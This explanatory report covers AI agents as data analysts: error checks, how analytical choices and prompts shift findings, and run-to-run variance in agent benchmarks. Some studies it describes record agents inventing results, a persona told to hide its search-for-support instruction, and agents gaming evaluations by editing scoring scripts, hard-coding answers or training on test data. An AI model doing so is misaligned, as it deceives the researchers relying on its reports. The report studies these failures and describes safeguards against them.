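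An AI model from a different developer can make a first pass at the third step if it is given the code. In the preprint Maier describes, AI referees that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI models detect errors in policy research. The share of errors found by the best models rose from about 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. The 99% comes from tests with a single error and doesn't count false alarms, so a person still has to examine each finding.

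### Two tests that need only the paper

Researchers could check a paper's arithmetic long before AI agents wrote papers. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount, a program called statcheck recomputes p-values from the other statistics that a paper reports. A z statistic of 1.80 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.072, so a paper that prints p = 0.04 beside it contains a mistake. In a 2016 study, statcheck went through about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers written by people and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

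The GRIM test, from 2017, checks whether an average is possible at all. Suppose 25 people rate a product in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The 25 ratings must add up to a whole number, but 25 × 3.47 is 86.75. The nearest possible totals are 86 and 87:

- 86/25 = 3.44
- 87/25 = 3.48

No set of 25 whole-number ratings has a mean that rounds to 3.47, so either the mean or the number of people is wrong.

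The test becomes weaker as the sample grows. With 25 ratings, only 25 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a random typing error has about a one-in-four chance of passing. With 100 or more ratings, every ending is possible and the test can't detect any errors. It also can't detect a misattributed mean, because the mean from a different group of 25 people would pass too.

A failed test is a reason to check the ratings before accusing anyone. If six of the 25 people skipped the question and the other 19 ratings add up to 66, the mean is 66/19, or 3.47. In that case, the reported average was right, and the paper only needs to correct the number of people who answered.

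## Many AI analysts, one dataset: how analytical choices change a finding

A finding may depend on how researchers chose to analyse the data, even if every number in the paper can be traced to its source file. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known example with human analysts. In a project published in 2018, 29 teams used the same football data to test whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

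The teams made different analytical choices, which are decisions with more than one defensible option. For example, an analyst of these data has to decide whether to adjust for a player's position and what to do with players whose skin tone nobody rated. Projects with dozens of human teams take months or years to organise. AI agents can complete a similar project in about a day, which helps researchers measure how much these choices change a finding but also lets an author run many analyses and publish the most convenient one.

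### Three datasets, 4,946 analyses

Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the football data, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. For each dataset they fixed the hypothesis and the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis should estimate. For the football data, the estimand was the difference in the probability of a red card between players with dark and light skin, after adjusting for other factors.

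Without a fixed estimand, analysts can seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose referees send off 6 in 1,000 players with dark skin and 5 in 1,000 with light skin. One analyst reports a difference of 0.1 percentage points and another a ratio of 1.2. Both are right, but the difference sounds negligible and the ratio sounds large.

The agents ran on four language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent cleaned the data, chose the variables and the statistical model, and decided whether the results supported the hypothesis. An AI auditor, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full record of each run, including the code and its output. It checked whether the agent had estimated the right quantity and had produced the numbers it reported. The audit was necessary because some agents in pilot runs had invented their results, and others had recalled the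 published football finding instead of analysing the data.

The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%), but their estimates still disagreed. Bertran and colleagues show this with a specification curve, which plots the estimate and confidence interval from each specification, or complete set of analytical choices, in order from lowest to highest estimate. Marks below the curve show which choices produced each estimate. If the marks for one option cluster at the left, that option tends to give low estimates. The voter survey was used to test whether people who watch more television news have policy positions more closely linked to their ideology, and the estimates ranged from negative to positive.

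The auditor's verdicts are uncertain too. The auditor rejected 18% of the runs by its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 26% to 48% for the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have produced the best analyses of the four, but a model could also be less likely to reject analytical choices it tends to make itself.

### What the prompt did to the conclusion

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions, using five versions that they call personas:

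| Persona | What the prompt told the agent | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing about the likely answer | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and the data should confirm it | 22% |
| Confirmation seeking | Search widely for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation seeking | The same, by any means, without mentioning the instruction in the report | 57% |

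Analyses by the last persona supported the hypothesis more often than those by the first, by 34 percentage points in the voter survey and 66 in the programming trial. The auditor removed many of the most aggressive analyses, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Results from the negative and positive personas differed only modestly, so telling an agent what to expect had much less effect than telling it to search for support.

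However, a belief alone can have a clear effect if the agent tries enough analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents one of two opposing beliefs on each of four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one for its report.

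On the immigration question, human researchers with opposing views had earlier analysed the same survey data. Their average estimates of how much welfare support changes with each one-point rise in the immigrant share differed by 2.8 percentage points. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection with attitudes, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points, a gap their choices must have produced.

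The gap was close to zero in the first round and widened as the agents saw more results. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, since Bertran and colleagues did not require their agents to fit 100 models. The agents' notes show how the gap grew. Two agents with opposite beliefs found nearly the same negative relationship and responded in different ways, either of which could appear in a respectable paper. One treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and controlled for them.

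An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%), and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined (78%). Each agent's search cost about $1.68, so an author who wanted a particular answer could run twenty searches for about $34 and publish one analysis that looked sound, with little chance that reviewers would notice.

Bertran and colleagues therefore want authors to publish their exact prompts, just as they publish code and data. A reader who saw "find the strongest defensible support" in a prompt would interpret the result differently, and the strongest persona was told to leave that instruction out of the report. This is a stronger reason for disclosing prompts than the usual one, which is to let others repeat the work.

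### Did trading rise or fall?

Agents also disagree when they all receive the same neutral instructions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agents worked separately and tested six hypotheses about the market, including whether trading volume had changed between 2015 and 2024.

Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year. Those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be true because dollar volume is the number of shares multiplied by their price, as this invented example shows:

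| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares traded | 100 million | 95 million | −5% |
| Average price | $200 | $222 | +11% |
| Dollar volume | $20.0 billion | $21.1 billion | +5.5% |

This one choice explained 95% of the variance in the agents' volume estimates. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) was 10.7 percentage points across all agents, but at most 0.25 points among agents that used the same measure.

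All 150 volume estimates were statistically significant, so a reader of any single report would have seen a clear trend and no sign that the opposite trend was equally easy to find.

The choice of AI model affected the choice of measure. To test how efficient the market was, 87% of agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, a measure of how closely successive price changes are related, while all agents running Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio. For volume, 34 of 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A team that used only Codex could have mistaken its agents' shared tendency to count shares for agreement about the answer.

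### Why AI peer review did not help

Gao and Xiao then had two AI reviewers comment on each report and asked the agents to revise their work. Although 42% of the agents changed their measure, the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. On trading volume, 41% of the agents moved towards the middle estimate and 40% moved away.

The reviewers had instructions to point out weaknesses, and both measures of volume have some. An agent that had counted shares could learn why dollars might be better, while an agent that had used dollars could learn why shares might be. Criticism of this kind gives agents reasons to change their measure without directing them all to the same one.

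In the last stage, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised its own again. Among agents that ended up with the same type of measure, the spread of estimates fell by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents using autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the top reports had used. On volume, 87% of the agents measuring in dollars switched to shares, but 68% of those measuring in shares switched to dollars, so the two groups largely swapped measures without a good reason.

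Authors should give little weight to agreement among agents that have read one another's work. Agreement is better evidence when the agents worked separately, especially if they run on models from different companies.

### Listing the choices before seeing any results

Most of the 150 agents repeated choices that others had already made. Gao and Xiao therefore built a cheaper method for testing published papers, in which one agent lists the choices and others test them:

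1. An agent reproduces the paper's main result from the authors' data and code.
2. A second agent lists every choice a competent researcher would face, with all plausible options, including ones it suspects are wrong. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A third agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option has to address the paper's claim, suit the design of the study statistically, and differ from the other options in more than name. The agent judges the authors' own choices by the same standard.
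4. The same agent picks the four to eight most important choices, and combines their valid options into a grid of roughly 100 to 250 specifications. It also chooses the test of statistical significance. All of this happens before any agent has estimated an alternative.
5. A fourth agent runs the whole grid, and a fifth checks the code.

The order matters because an agent that had seen the findings could rate an option invalid just for giving an inconvenient result. The code check was also useful. For example, it found that the real effect had contaminated a test for effects where none should exist.

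Two percentages summarise each paper. The first is the share of specifications in which the effect has the same sign as the published one. The second, which Gao and Xiao call the survival rate, is the share in which the effect has the same sign and is significant at the 5% level. The decisive choice is the one that changes the survival rate most. In one paper, the survival rate was 58% among specifications that used the paper's own definition of the outcome but only 2% among those that used another valid definition.

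### Ten papers from one journal

Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten papers from a management journal, for about $56 and three hours of agent time each. They kept the papers anonymous, since sensitivity to a choice does not show that the authors did anything wrong. These are five of the ten:

| Paper | Keeps the sign | Also significant | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The definition of the outcome |
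| C | 95% | 3% | Whether the test treats neighbouring units as independent |
| E | 22% | 0% | Comparing newly treated units with ones already treated |
| H | 77% | 0% | The test of significance |
| J | 93% | 47% | A check for an effect before the treatment began |

Paper C illustrates how tests commonly exaggerate the evidence by treating related observations as independent. Suppose a law takes effect in 10 of 20 regions, each with 1,000 firms. A local recession or a new motorway affects all the firms in a region together, so the data are closer to 20 independent observations than to 20,000 for judging whether the law worked. When the agents in Paper C allowed for this, the p-value of the authors' own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15, although the estimated effect changed little.

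A high survival rate means little if all the specifications share the same flaw. In Paper J, 91 specifications survived, nearly half of the total, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the treatment started, so something else was probably causing the difference.

Authors often said nothing about the choices that mattered most. Five of the ten papers also contained a specific reassurance that their own data contradicted, such as a statement that the result was similar when certain regions were excluded. When authors identified and defended an important choice, the agents often found that the authors were right.

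Ten papers, some hand-picked, can't show how common these problems are. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, extended the approach to 324 papers, mostly in finance. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of the defensible options. On average, 68% of the specifications kept the published sign and 25% were also significant, this time at the looser 10% level. In 16% of the claims that reported an effect, a single choice decided the result. Authors had not mentioned 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to their claims.

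The 25% figure may make the literature look worse than it is, because some of the apparent fragility comes from imperfect copies of the data. The agents usually had to rebuild the data themselves, and they reproduced only 42% of the original main estimates. Where they succeeded, 41% of the specifications kept the original sign and were significant, compared with 14% where they failed.

Gao and Xiao also warn against expecting a result to hold in every specification, because a real effect can lose significance when an analytical option adds noise. If referees required a result to pass every check, authors would report only the checks that it passed.

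### The ratings are judgments too

An agent can test only the choices that it or another agent has thought of. In an earlier study with a similar design, 58% of the human teams measured relative changes from year to year, but all 150 agents in the trading study fitted a trend line instead. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged this, but a specification curve built from their analyses would still have left out the most common human approach.

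The ratings also depend on the model that makes them. Gao and Xiao had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the whole procedure on the ten papers. Its ratings matched those of the first model, Claude Opus 5, on 221 of 334 comparable options (66%), and the overall verdicts agreed for six papers. For the others, the survival rates differed widely:

| Paper | First model | Second model | Reason for the difference |
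|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | A different test of significance |
| D, main outcome | 78% | 0% | The second model thought there were too few units for any informative test |
| H | 0% | 38% | A different test of significance |
| I | 10% | 46% | The second model never proposed a control that the first always used |

GPT-6 Astra then rated the options for Papers A, D and H, and accepted none of the proposed tests for two of these papers. In these cases the models disagreed about statistics much as human experts do, and adding more models would not settle which was right. "30% of valid specifications" therefore means 30% of those a particular model rated valid. Authors should publish the ratings with reasons, and a person who knows the field should be able to overrule them.

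Including poor analyses in a multiverse can also hide a sound result. An author with a strong reason for using one method should give that reason, and may rate the alternatives invalid as long as readers can see the decision.

### Choices that never reach the text

Many choices are so small that no one thinks to list them. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six language models to write code for a routine analysis of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The analysis included working out how often officials were reappointed and whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, settings and prompt style.

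The estimates fell into clusters that differed in size and sometimes in sign, even among attempts with identical settings. The differences came mainly from decisions about preparing the data, such as how to sort the records, which ones to include and what to do with missing values. For example, if two appointments have the same date, the sorting rule decides which one counts as the first. Most estimates were not significant, but a few could have led to a different conclusion. The models wrote their code in one go without seeing any results, so an agent that can inspect its output might do better. Cui and Alexander recommend running such an analysis several times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at all the results.

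A method section would seldom mention a sorting rule, so in *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) looked for choices in the code. Their software uses language models to extract each decision from an analysis script, group equivalent decisions, and find where the analyses differ. They applied it to 204 of the AI analyses of the football data and to scripts from 19 of the original human teams.

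It found 317 such decision points, though most affected only a few analyses. Seventeen of them came up in at least a quarter of the analyses, which were substantially split over what to do. The choice most closely associated with the final verdict was how to calculate the standard errors, a detail many readers would skip. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. Bertran and colleagues had sorted choices into a fixed list of categories, but a third of the items they extracted from these analyses did not fit any of them.

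These counts are approximate. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping on identical input, the number of points ranged from 281 to 317, and using a different model as the reader roughly doubled the share of unreported decisions. Whatever the exact figures, an agent that summarises its own choices from memory or from the draft paper will miss some that a search of the code would find.

### Why one confidence interval is too narrow

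A confidence interval covers only the variation within one fixed procedure, as in the earlier example with five seeds, so it can't include the effect of choosing a different analysis.

In the trading study, a larger sample would have narrowed the intervals around the 6.1% rise and the 4.6% fall without bringing the two estimates closer together. For four of the six hypotheses, the interquartile range across agents was more than three times the typical agent's standard error.

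Miao and colleagues measured both kinds of uncertainty for the immigration question. Across 4,392 analyses that had passed AI review, the middle 95% of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis (0.040 compared with 0.014). About 71% of the estimates were negative, but the range included significant results in both directions.

They also propose an "m-value" to show how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run on the same data. To calculate it, they find the share of analyses with a result at least as low as the reported one and the share with a result at least as high, then double the smaller share. If 66 of the 4,392 analyses gave a result at least as low, the share would be 1.5% and the m-value 0.03. A p-value instead measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect.

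Among the significant results that human teams reported on this question, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with selective reporting. That may be right, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents' analyses used, and a result can look extreme for that reason too. A low m-value is a good reason to ask about the choice of method, but it does not show that the result is wrong.

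### What to report

Authors should first separate choices about what to measure from choices about how to measure it. Dollar volume and share volume are different quantities, and averaging their trends would describe neither. A paper should say which one it means and, if the question allows both, report both. Gao and Xiao likewise leave options that change the estimand out of the survival rate. For the remaining choices, the study of text-message reminders at a clinic, the invented example used earlier for disclosure statements, could report:

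> Before fitting any model, the agent listed 31 analytical choices. A model from another company rated the options, and R. Khan reviewed the ratings and changed two. Five choices had more than one valid option, which gave 96 specifications. Reminders reduced missed appointments in 90 of them (94%), and the reduction was significant in 62 (65%). Significance depended most on whether we counted late cancellations as missed appointments. The reduction was significant in 44 of the 48 specifications that counted them and in 18 of the 48 that did not. We count them because the clinic cannot refill those slots. The repository contains all the prompts, the ratings with reasons, and the results of every analysis the agent ran, including 11 that were not among the 96 specifications.

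The result is clearly more reliable for a clinic that loses money on late cancellations than for one that can fill the slots. The usual sentence, "results were robust to alternative specifications", would have hidden this difference. A statement that reports it would also answer ACORN's question about the flexibility of the analysis.

The percentages are easy to manipulate. Suppose a result holds under one of two definitions of the outcome, so the share is 50%. If the authors split the favourable definition into three nearly identical versions, the result holds in three cases out of four and the share rises to 75%. The results for each option are harder to inflate this way and tell readers more than the overall share. Because the percentages can be manipulated, journals should not set a minimum.

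Authors have more reason to shorten the list of every analysis than any other part of the disclosure. Agents make this list the easiest part to produce, because software can save each model as the agent fits it, whereas human analysts rarely record what they tried and abandoned. The software should save the prompts in the same log, because an agent will omit an instruction from its report if the instruction tells it to.

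## Repeated runs of the same agent: seeds, implementation and evaluation protocol

An agent can give different results on repeated runs even when the data, prompt and analysis plan stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve coding-agent set-ups ten times each and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores of the same set-up. They write that most papers on such agents report a score from a single run, and that many announce improvements of 2 or 3 points, which chance alone can produce.

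### Ten runs of each set-up

The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the agent reads the description and edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the edits solved the problem. The score is the percentage of problems solved.

A coding agent consists of a language model and the agent software around it, which gives the model tools, passes back their output and decides when to stop. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three open-weight models with two such programs, R2E-Gym and their own nano-agent, and ran each pair at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. That made 60,000 attempts. These are six of the twelve set-ups:

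| Model | Agent software | Temperature | Mean of ten runs | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4–26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8–25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8–32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2–21.4% |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8–65.0% |
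| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 1.5 | 32.2–37.0% |

Suppose a team ran the first set-up once and got 21.4%, then made a change that had no real effect and got 26.4% on the next run. The team could in good faith report a five-point improvement.

The standard deviation is a better figure to quote than the range, because the range grows with the number of runs. Ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations. The standard deviations here were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, so we would expect ranges of roughly 2 to 5.5 points from ten runs and wider ranges from a hundred.

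None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, but stronger models' results still vary between runs. *Beyond Final Scores* tested seven frontier models on 36 long research and engineering tasks and describes their performance as "highly variable across runs".

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the spread

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and at temperature 0 the program running the model always picks the most probable one. In theory, the same prompt then produces the same text every time.

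In practice, the token probabilities themselves shift slightly between runs. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice stays at 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The chips that run large models split the work into parallel pieces and process requests in batches, and both can affect the order. The errors are far smaller than in this example, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can change which one ranks first.

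From then on, each run continues from a different text. In one case Bjarnason and colleagues describe, Qwen3-32B, running at temperature 0, had to change part of Django, a web framework. Two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

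Setting the temperature to 0 mostly delayed the point at which repeated runs diverged. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference moved from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in the run. Temperature 0 also lowered that agent's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a team that chose it to make results repeatable would have reported a much lower score and still not had repeatable results.

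### Separating the sources of variation

A mean and standard deviation from ten runs show how much the score moves but not why. The remedy depends on the source:

| Source | What changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Starting weights and the order of the data | Train again with other seeds |
| Evaluation sampling | Random choices during the test | Test the same trained model again |
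| Agent software | Tools, limits and instructions | Run the same model in another program |
| Model version | What a provider serves under the same name | Record dates, and repeat a fixed set of tasks later |
| Grader | The tests, scoring rules or LLM judge | Grade the same outputs in another way |

Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that results in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, can change with the seed and with implementation details. Reveron-Fonseca (2026) recounts this finding in *Memory or a Clock?* and measures how much each factor contributed to the variation in one small example.

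The example comes from XLand-MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. A network sees only the cells in front of it and has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained an LSTM, which has a memory, and a smaller network without one, using the same 30 seeds for each. Every trained network then played 64 test maps and replayed them three times with its weights unchanged. The LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of the maps and the other network on 58.9%.

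Three kinds of variation affect the score that one training seed gets on a fixed set of maps. Some seeds produce better networks overall. Some networks happen to suit particular maps. And because a network picks its moves partly at random, it may succeed on a map once and fail the next time. With m maps and r evaluations, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map)/m + σ²(evaluation)/(m × r)

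For the network without memory, the three components were 0.0032, 0.0184 and 0.1313. With 64 maps and one evaluation, V is 0.0032 + 0.00029 + 0.00205, or about 0.0055, so evaluation noise accounts for 37% of it. Testing each network three times would reduce V by only a quarter, whereas training three times as many networks would cut the variance of the average by two thirds.

The balance was very different when Reveron-Fonseca reported results in another common way, as a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had "acquired" the task, based on two consecutive test results above a threshold. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variation in that verdict, since a little luck can change it from "no" to "yes" for a network close to the threshold. Replaying the saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTMs. To detect a difference of ten percentage points between the two designs, a study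 would need 11 seeds if it compared success rates but 93 if it compared verdicts.

More seeds do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited set of maps or problems. With 64 maps, the differences between maps alone leave an uncertainty of about seven points either way in how well the network without memory would do on new maps. Similarly, ten runs on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified give a precise score for those problems but cannot show how an agent would do on others.

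### When the software changes the ranking

In the SWE-bench experiment, changing only the agent software could move a score far more than chance did. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems with nano-agent but only 34.9% with R2E-Gym. The two programs differ in many ways, including how many times the model may use its tools per problem (500 in nano-agent, 100 in R2E-Gym). A paper that names the model but not the agent software omits a choice that changed the score here by almost 29 points.

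One might still hope that the better program is better for every model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, found a case in September 2026 where it was not. Their agents received working code that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, and had to improve it. The score is the AUC, the chance that the finished predictor ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one. It comes from a million flights that the agents never saw. The starting code scores 0.7148. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran three programs with two models, 52 times for each combination:

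| Agent software | Mean AUC with GLM-5.3 Flash | Mean AUC with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7403 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7441 |
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7456 |

The order reverses completely. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed this only after seeing the data and treat it as a pattern to test. Pi beat OpenCode again in further runs with a larger model, GLM-5.3, which makes it more credible that the best program depends on the model.

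All six means were within 0.0095 of one another, while the typical standard deviation between runs of a single combination was 0.0107. If two programs were compared on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker one would score higher between 28% and 44% of the time. Even for the widest gap between two programs, a reliable comparison would need about 66 runs of each.

Almost none of this variation came from the seed of the final program. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained finished predictors, the scores changed by only about 0.0002. The agents had written a different program in each run. Authors who run an agent once and then rerun its code with ten seeds would therefore report a tiny error bar that leaves out the variation between runs of the agent.

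Model versions are harder to control. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of each program and the name of each model, but outside companies hosted the models and could change the model behind a name without any record. Authors who use hosted models should at least report the dates of their runs and alternate between the systems they compare, so that an unannounced change affects all of them.

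An implementation detail can also create a difference that persists however many seeds are run. In XLand-MiniGrid, the LSTM's lead of 25 points held on 29 of 30 seeds, with a tie on the other. This looked like a clear benefit of memory, but the LSTM could also count its steps, which is useful when time runs out after 32. Reveron-Fonseca added the step number as an input to a network of the same size without memory. Its success rate on new maps rose from 65.1% to 91.7%, compared with 95.0% for the LSTM. This fairer baseline showed that most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing the step number, which repeated runs alone could not have shown.

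### How many runs a comparison needs

Researchers can work out beforehand how many runs they need, which statisticians call a power analysis. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the smallest improvement worth detecting. If a team runs each of two systems n times, the difference between their means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The improvement has to be large compared with that error, which leads to:

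n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

Here z₁ depends on how often the team will tolerate reporting a difference between equal systems, and z₂ on how often it will tolerate missing a real one. For the usual 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, which means a real improvement of size δ would be statistically significant four times out of five.

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points. To detect a gain of 2 points, the formula gives 2 × 2.80² × 1.5²/2², or 8.8, so a team needs 9 runs of each system. Halving the gain quadruples the number:

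| True improvement | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs of each | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With a single run of each system and σ at 1.5, the scores of two equally good systems would differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time. If one system really were 2 points better, it would still score lower about 17% of the time.

The formula assumes that σ is known. A team that runs each system once cannot estimate it from its own results, so the "1" in the last row only makes sense if somebody has already measured the variation in a similar set-up. σ also includes only what varies between the runs, so if all nine runs use one trained model, it excludes variation from the training seed.

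### Reporting the best run

Selecting the best of several runs makes a system look better than it is. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten exceeds the true mean by 1.54 standard deviations on average. With σ at 1.5 points, the inflation is:

| Runs | Average advantage of the best run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 |

Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% across runs on R2E-Gym at temperature 0, and its best run scored 25.2%, 2.9 points higher. An author who compared the best of ten runs of a new agent with a single run of an old one could report a 2-point gain even if the new agent were no better.

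Choosing the best run separately for each task inflates the score much more. Suppose an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 runs. For three of those runs picked at random, the chance that at least one solved the task is 1 − (6 × 5 × 4)/(10 × 9 × 8), or 83%, while the chance that all three did is only 3%. Across a whole benchmark, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs, and 15.5% in all five.

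Some benchmarks for research agents state that they report the best of several runs. *InnoGym* (2025), which tests whether agents can find new and better solutions, gives the best of three runs and leaves out invalid submissions. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, each model explores a set of virtual worlds three times, and the score uses its best run in each world. For a second benchmark, ARIA ran every configuration 50 times to see how results varied and how runs failed. Disclosing the use of best-of-three scores is honest, but readers still cannot work out the mean from them. Under *InnoGym*'s rule, an agent that fails twice and does well once gets the same score as one that does equally well all three times. Authors should report the mean and the number of failed runs next to the best score.

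Keeping the best attempt is reasonable if the aim is one good product. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested this by rejecting attempts that broke the rules, choosing the best of the rest on one set of flights, and scoring it on another. With three attempts, the median AUC was 0.0081 higher than with one. A team that would run the agent three times in practice can report that score, as long as it gives any competing system three attempts too.

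The check for broken rules found that ten of the 312 runs had violated them, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and the seven highest-scoring runs were among them. Excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the differences between the averages.

### When the evaluation itself is faulty

Repeating a faulty evaluation can narrow the confidence interval around a score without making the score valid. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents published scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve on the best known result. In a pilot with 12 tasks, each agent received the original code and data and reported its own score. Agents gamed the evaluation in five tasks. Some scored themselves on a favourable part of the test set or used test data to choose a model. Others changed the scoring script or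 wrote the final answers directly into the code.

Zhong and colleagues do not assume bad intent. Many of the original repositories lacked clear scoring rules or a fixed split between training and test data, so an agent trying to raise its score had many ways to do so without improving the model. The researchers reproduced each published result, fixed the data split and assigned three jobs to separate agents. One agent improves the model without access to the test data, another runs the submitted model on that data, and a third reads the whole record for signs of cheating.

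With this protocol, the auditors flagged no run on any of the 25 tasks in the final benchmark. All the auditors were AI models, but they came from three companies and caught every known case of cheating from the pilot. People also checked a sample of the clean runs. Withholding the test data probably did more to prevent cheating than the auditing, because it makes most of the tricks from the pilot impossible.

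The results still have a selection effect, because Zhong and colleagues ran an agent again from the start if it left no usable model after its 12 hours. The average improvement of 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore describes only runs that produced a usable model. A laboratory that pays for every run would also want to know how many runs failed to produce one.

### An agent that measures the noise first

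A research agent that runs dozens of experiments will almost certainly find a lucky seed among them. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built safeguards against this into theirs. The agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, tunes small neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. In the first problem the spacecraft has to reach a target, and the score is its average distance from the target at the end. The procedure has five steps:

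1. Run the default settings with ten seeds. The average miss was 4.04 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.26.
2. Let the agent search, running each new combination of settings once. After 57 experiments, the best run missed by 0.094 metres.
3. Take the few best combinations and run them again with new seeds that played no part in the search.
4. Accept a combination only if its new mean beats the default by at least two of the standard deviations from step 1, and every rerun meets any safety conditions.
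5. Undo the agent's changes one at a time to see which ones mattered.

A network with 640 units per layer had produced the best single run, but one with 512 did better in reruns over ten new seeds. Jain and Linares report the 512-unit network's mean of 0.101 metres as their result, and give the 0.094 only for reference.

The effect was larger in the second problem, where the spacecraft has to dock without entering a forbidden zone. Lower scores are better, and the best single run scored 0.33. The same settings averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds, and the results varied widely. A wider network averaged 0.38 with a much smaller spread, and it stayed out of the zone every time. Without step 3, the paper would have recommended the less reliable network and reported its score as 0.33 instead of 0.61.

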